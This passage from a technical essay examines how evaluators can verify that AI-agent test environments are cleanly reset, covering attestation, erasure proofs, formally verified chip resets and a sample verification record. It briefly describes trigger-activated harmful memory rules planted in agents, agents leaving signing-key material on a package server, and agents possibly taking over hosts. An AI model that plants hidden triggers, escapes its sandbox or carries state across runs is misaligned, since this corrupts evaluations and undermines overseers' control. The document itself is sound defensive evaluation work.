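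Some leftover state will have no effect during the comparison between a reused environment and a new one. AgentCanary includes 104 tasks in which the agent's memory already contains a harmful rule tied to an ordinary phrase, such as "according to my standard performance testing procedure". The rule may do nothing until a task includes that phrase, so a reused environment containing it could match a new one for thousands of runs.

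The two groups can also match because both are contaminated. If the new sandboxes use the same package server as the reused ones, an altered package on that server will affect both. A fair comparison needs new copies of the shared services, and these are often the most expensive part of the test.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a computer give another machine signed evidence of the software it loaded. It depends on a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, to hold the signing key where ordinary programs cannot read it.

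When the computer starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends that hash to the chip. The chip combines the hash with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Software can add to this value but cannot set it back to an earlier one without a restart. To check the computer, a verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs that number together with its current value, and the verifier compares the value with the one it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from sending an old signed answer again.

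Checking the chip's signature is stronger than relying on the version the operating system reports, because a modified kernel cannot produce the chip's signature for an unmodified one. The ongoing work is mostly maintaining a list of approved values, since every firmware or kernel update changes the expected value.

Attestation shows what software the computer loaded, but not whether that software is safe. A program with a security flaw has the same hash before and after an agent discovers the flaw. If the agent then takes control of the program while it is running, the startup measurement is still correct even though the machine is compromised. The measurement also usually excludes data, so a valid attestation of OpenAI's package server would not have revealed the signing-key material that agents had left in its cache in July 2026.

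If an agent may have controlled a host, attestation after a rebuild is useful evidence that the approved software started. Comparing files and accounts covers the data that attestation omits.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A device can prove that it has erased its memory by showing that it has no room left for the old contents. Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed this in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* for small devices, such as sensors, that may contain malicious software.

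The verifier sends the device as much random data as its writable memory can hold, and the device has to return it. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can return all of it only by overwriting everything else. If the device secretly keeps k bits of old data, it has room for all but k bits of the random data and has to guess the rest. The probability that it answers correctly is then at most

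2⁻ᵏ.

Hiding even a 20-bit value would succeed less than once in a million attempts, and hiding a 128-bit encryption key would practically never succeed.

Returning all the data doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a shorter reply. The device computes a checksum of the random data using a secret key that arrives only at the end of the transmission, so it can't process and discard each piece of data as it arrives.

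The proof fails if the device can use another computer. A device with an internet connection could forward the random data to a second machine, keep its malicious program, and get the answer from the second machine. The verifier also has to know exactly how much writable memory the device has, including any that is normally hidden.

Both conditions are hard to meet on a server. Sending the data is manageable, since filling 512 gigabytes of memory over a 10-gigabit connection takes about seven minutes. But a server also has memory in its drives, network cards and graphics processors, and the verifier may be unable to address all of it. The server would also have to be cut off from every other machine during the test. For drives, operators normally rely on the established methods of clearing, purging or destroying them.

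### Resets that leak nothing

A reset is reliable if nothing from before it affects what happens afterwards, even if it doesn't erase everything. Researchers have proved that resets in two small chip designs meet this condition.

*Notary* (Athalye, Belay and colleagues, 2019) describes a device the size of a USB stick for approving sensitive operations such as Bitcoin payments. The device runs programs from different developers one at a time, and resets the chip between them to prevent a malicious program from learning the previous one's secret keys.

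An ordinary reset is not enough to clear the chip, because the specification for its type of processor, RISC-V, leaves most of the processor's contents undefined after a reset. Turning off the power does not clear memory right away either. Athalye and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recovered images from a common type of memory after several minutes without power. In Athalye and colleagues' design, a short program runs immediately after the reset and clears whatever remains.

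Their formal condition is called deterministic start. Let s be the complete contents of the chip before the reset, including its memory and the hidden parts of its processor. Let reset(s) be the contents after one clock cycle with the reset signal on, and let runₙ be n further cycles with fixed inputs. The chip satisfies deterministic start if there is one state s_f such that

runₙ(reset(s)) = s_f for every possible s.

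An equivalent condition avoids having to specify s_f:

runₙ(reset(s)) = runₙ(reset(s′)) for every pair of states s and s′.

Two copies of the chip will be identical n cycles after a reset, whatever each contained before. A program that starts at that point cannot detect which program ran before it, or whether any did, so this chip meets the definition of "clean" given at the beginning.

There are too many pairs of states to test one by one, so Athalye and colleagues used a solver that represents them all symbolically. It either proves that no pair differs after the reset or produces one that does. They first ran the solver without a clearing program, and it found leftover state in the processor's registers, its instruction decoder and the circuits for its input and output pins. After they added instructions to clear the registers, the solver found more leftover state in the circuit that writes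 to memory, which they cleared with a dummy write. The final program has 58 instructions, and the solver proved that it brings the whole chip to a fixed state in 180,342 cycles, or 3.6 milliseconds.

The leftover state in the memory circuit is a good reason to prefer proof to inspection. Programs could not read it directly from any register or memory location, so someone working from a list of visible storage would have had no reason to clear it.

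Some chips can never satisfy deterministic start. If a chip has a counter of its total running time that no program can reset, two otherwise identical chips will always differ. Some leftover state is harmless because nothing can read it.

Moroze (2021), in *Kronos*, proved a less restrictive condition called output determinism. Let Out(s, i) be everything the chip outputs after it starts in state s, is reset and then receives the inputs i. The condition is

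Out(s, i) = Out(s′, i) for all states s and s′ and every sequence of inputs i.

Old data may stay in the chip as long as it never influences an output. This standard resembles the 1985 object-reuse rule but also covers differences in timing.

Moroze applied the condition to MicroTitan, a simplified version of an open-source security chip called OpenTitan. MicroTitan has about 4,300 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, compared with about 1,300 in Notary's chip. This revealed several leaks in OpenTitan's connections to other devices. After a reset, software could read one byte the chip had received earlier over its serial connection. Another connection could send an old byte to the attached device, and a third flaw might have exposed seven old bits to a program with precise enough timing. Moroze reported the serial leak, and the OpenTitan team accepted a fix, even though its security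 model did not treat that data as confidential.

### Why nobody has proved this for a cloud cluster

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The main MicroTitan proof took about three and a half hours on a computer with 40 processor cores. The time grows with the amount of memory the startup program has to clear, and Moroze estimated that it would reach hundreds of hours if MicroTitan had 128 kilobytes of memory, as Notary's chip does. A server with 512 gigabytes has about four million times as much. For one kind of buffer, proof time grew exponentially with the number of entries.

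Better methods can reduce this effort. *rtlv*, by Moroze, Athalye and colleagues, presents a technique for proving what a program does to a processor over many cycles. It can prove that startup code clears the processor's hidden state, a problem on which existing tools ran out of time. But a proof also needs a complete description of the circuits, which manufacturers of server processors, graphics processors and drives generally do not publish.

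The Kronos proof does not model storage that keeps its contents without power, which a cluster depends on for images, databases and logs. Returning all of this storage to one fixed state would erase data the next run needs, so someone would first have to specify which stored data may influence that run.

The other machines in the cluster matter even more. Output determinism compares two chips that receive the same inputs after the reset. Suppose run A leaves a file on a package server, and the evaluators then perfectly reset run A's machine. If run B downloads the file, the file is a new input. The proof for the machine is still correct, but run A has influenced run B. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the package server and everything it can reach, and the evaluators would have to reset all of those systems too, even though other people's runs may be using them at the time.

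Even the existing proofs rest on assumptions. Both projects assume that the proof software works correctly, and neither covers leaks through signals such as power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. In Kronos, a computer checked the parts of the chip separately, but Moroze gave only a paper sketch of the argument that combines the results.

Evaluators can still borrow the idea of comparing two starting states. They can fill one environment with files, accounts, processes and database rows, leave a second one unused, reset both, and compare them from outside. Any difference shows that the reset is faulty, but a match is evidence only that it removes the kinds of contamination they tried, whereas the proofs cover every possible state of the chip.

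### A verification record for one evaluation

Evaluators should keep the results of these checks in one record, stored with the scores. The record should begin with the boundary of the claim, the period it covers, the image's digest, and the versions of the model and harness. For each check, it should give the time, who or what performed it, and the source of the evidence. Evaluators can attach the open-effects record for operations still unfinished when the runs ended.

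The following example uses an imaginary coding evaluation with 300 runs on ten hosts. The sandboxes share a test database, and their only internet connection is through a gateway to the model provider.

| Place | Checks | Example result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Compare each new sandbox's files and processes with the clean record, from the host | No unexplained differences in 300 sandboxes | Answers that were already in the image |
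| Host and hardware | Compare volumes and accounts, verify each host's attestation, and confirm that the graphics memory was cleared | Nine hosts matched; the tenth had an unlisted volume | Firmware that the attestation does not cover |
| Shared services | Plant a marker in the database during each run, search for it in the next, and compare the database with its clean copy | No leaks in 300 probes; a limit of about 1% if the probes were independent | Other routes through the database, such as response times |
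| Public internet and other organisations | Review the gateway's log and test from a sandbox that other addresses are unreachable | All recorded connections went to the model provider | Actions by tools that run on the provider's own servers |
| The model and its software | Search each run's first request for earlier markers, confirm that memory starts empty and response caching is off, and compare model versions | No markers; one model version throughout | Data the provider stores, and any later training on the transcripts |

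Evaluators should mark any check they did not perform as "not checked", because a reader may take an empty cell to mean that there was nothing to find. They should also keep failed checks in the record after fixing the problem. In the example, deleting the unlisted volume protects later runs but does not correct earlier scores. The evaluators still have to find out which run created the volume and which later runs could read it, then repeat those runs or analyse them as a connected group.
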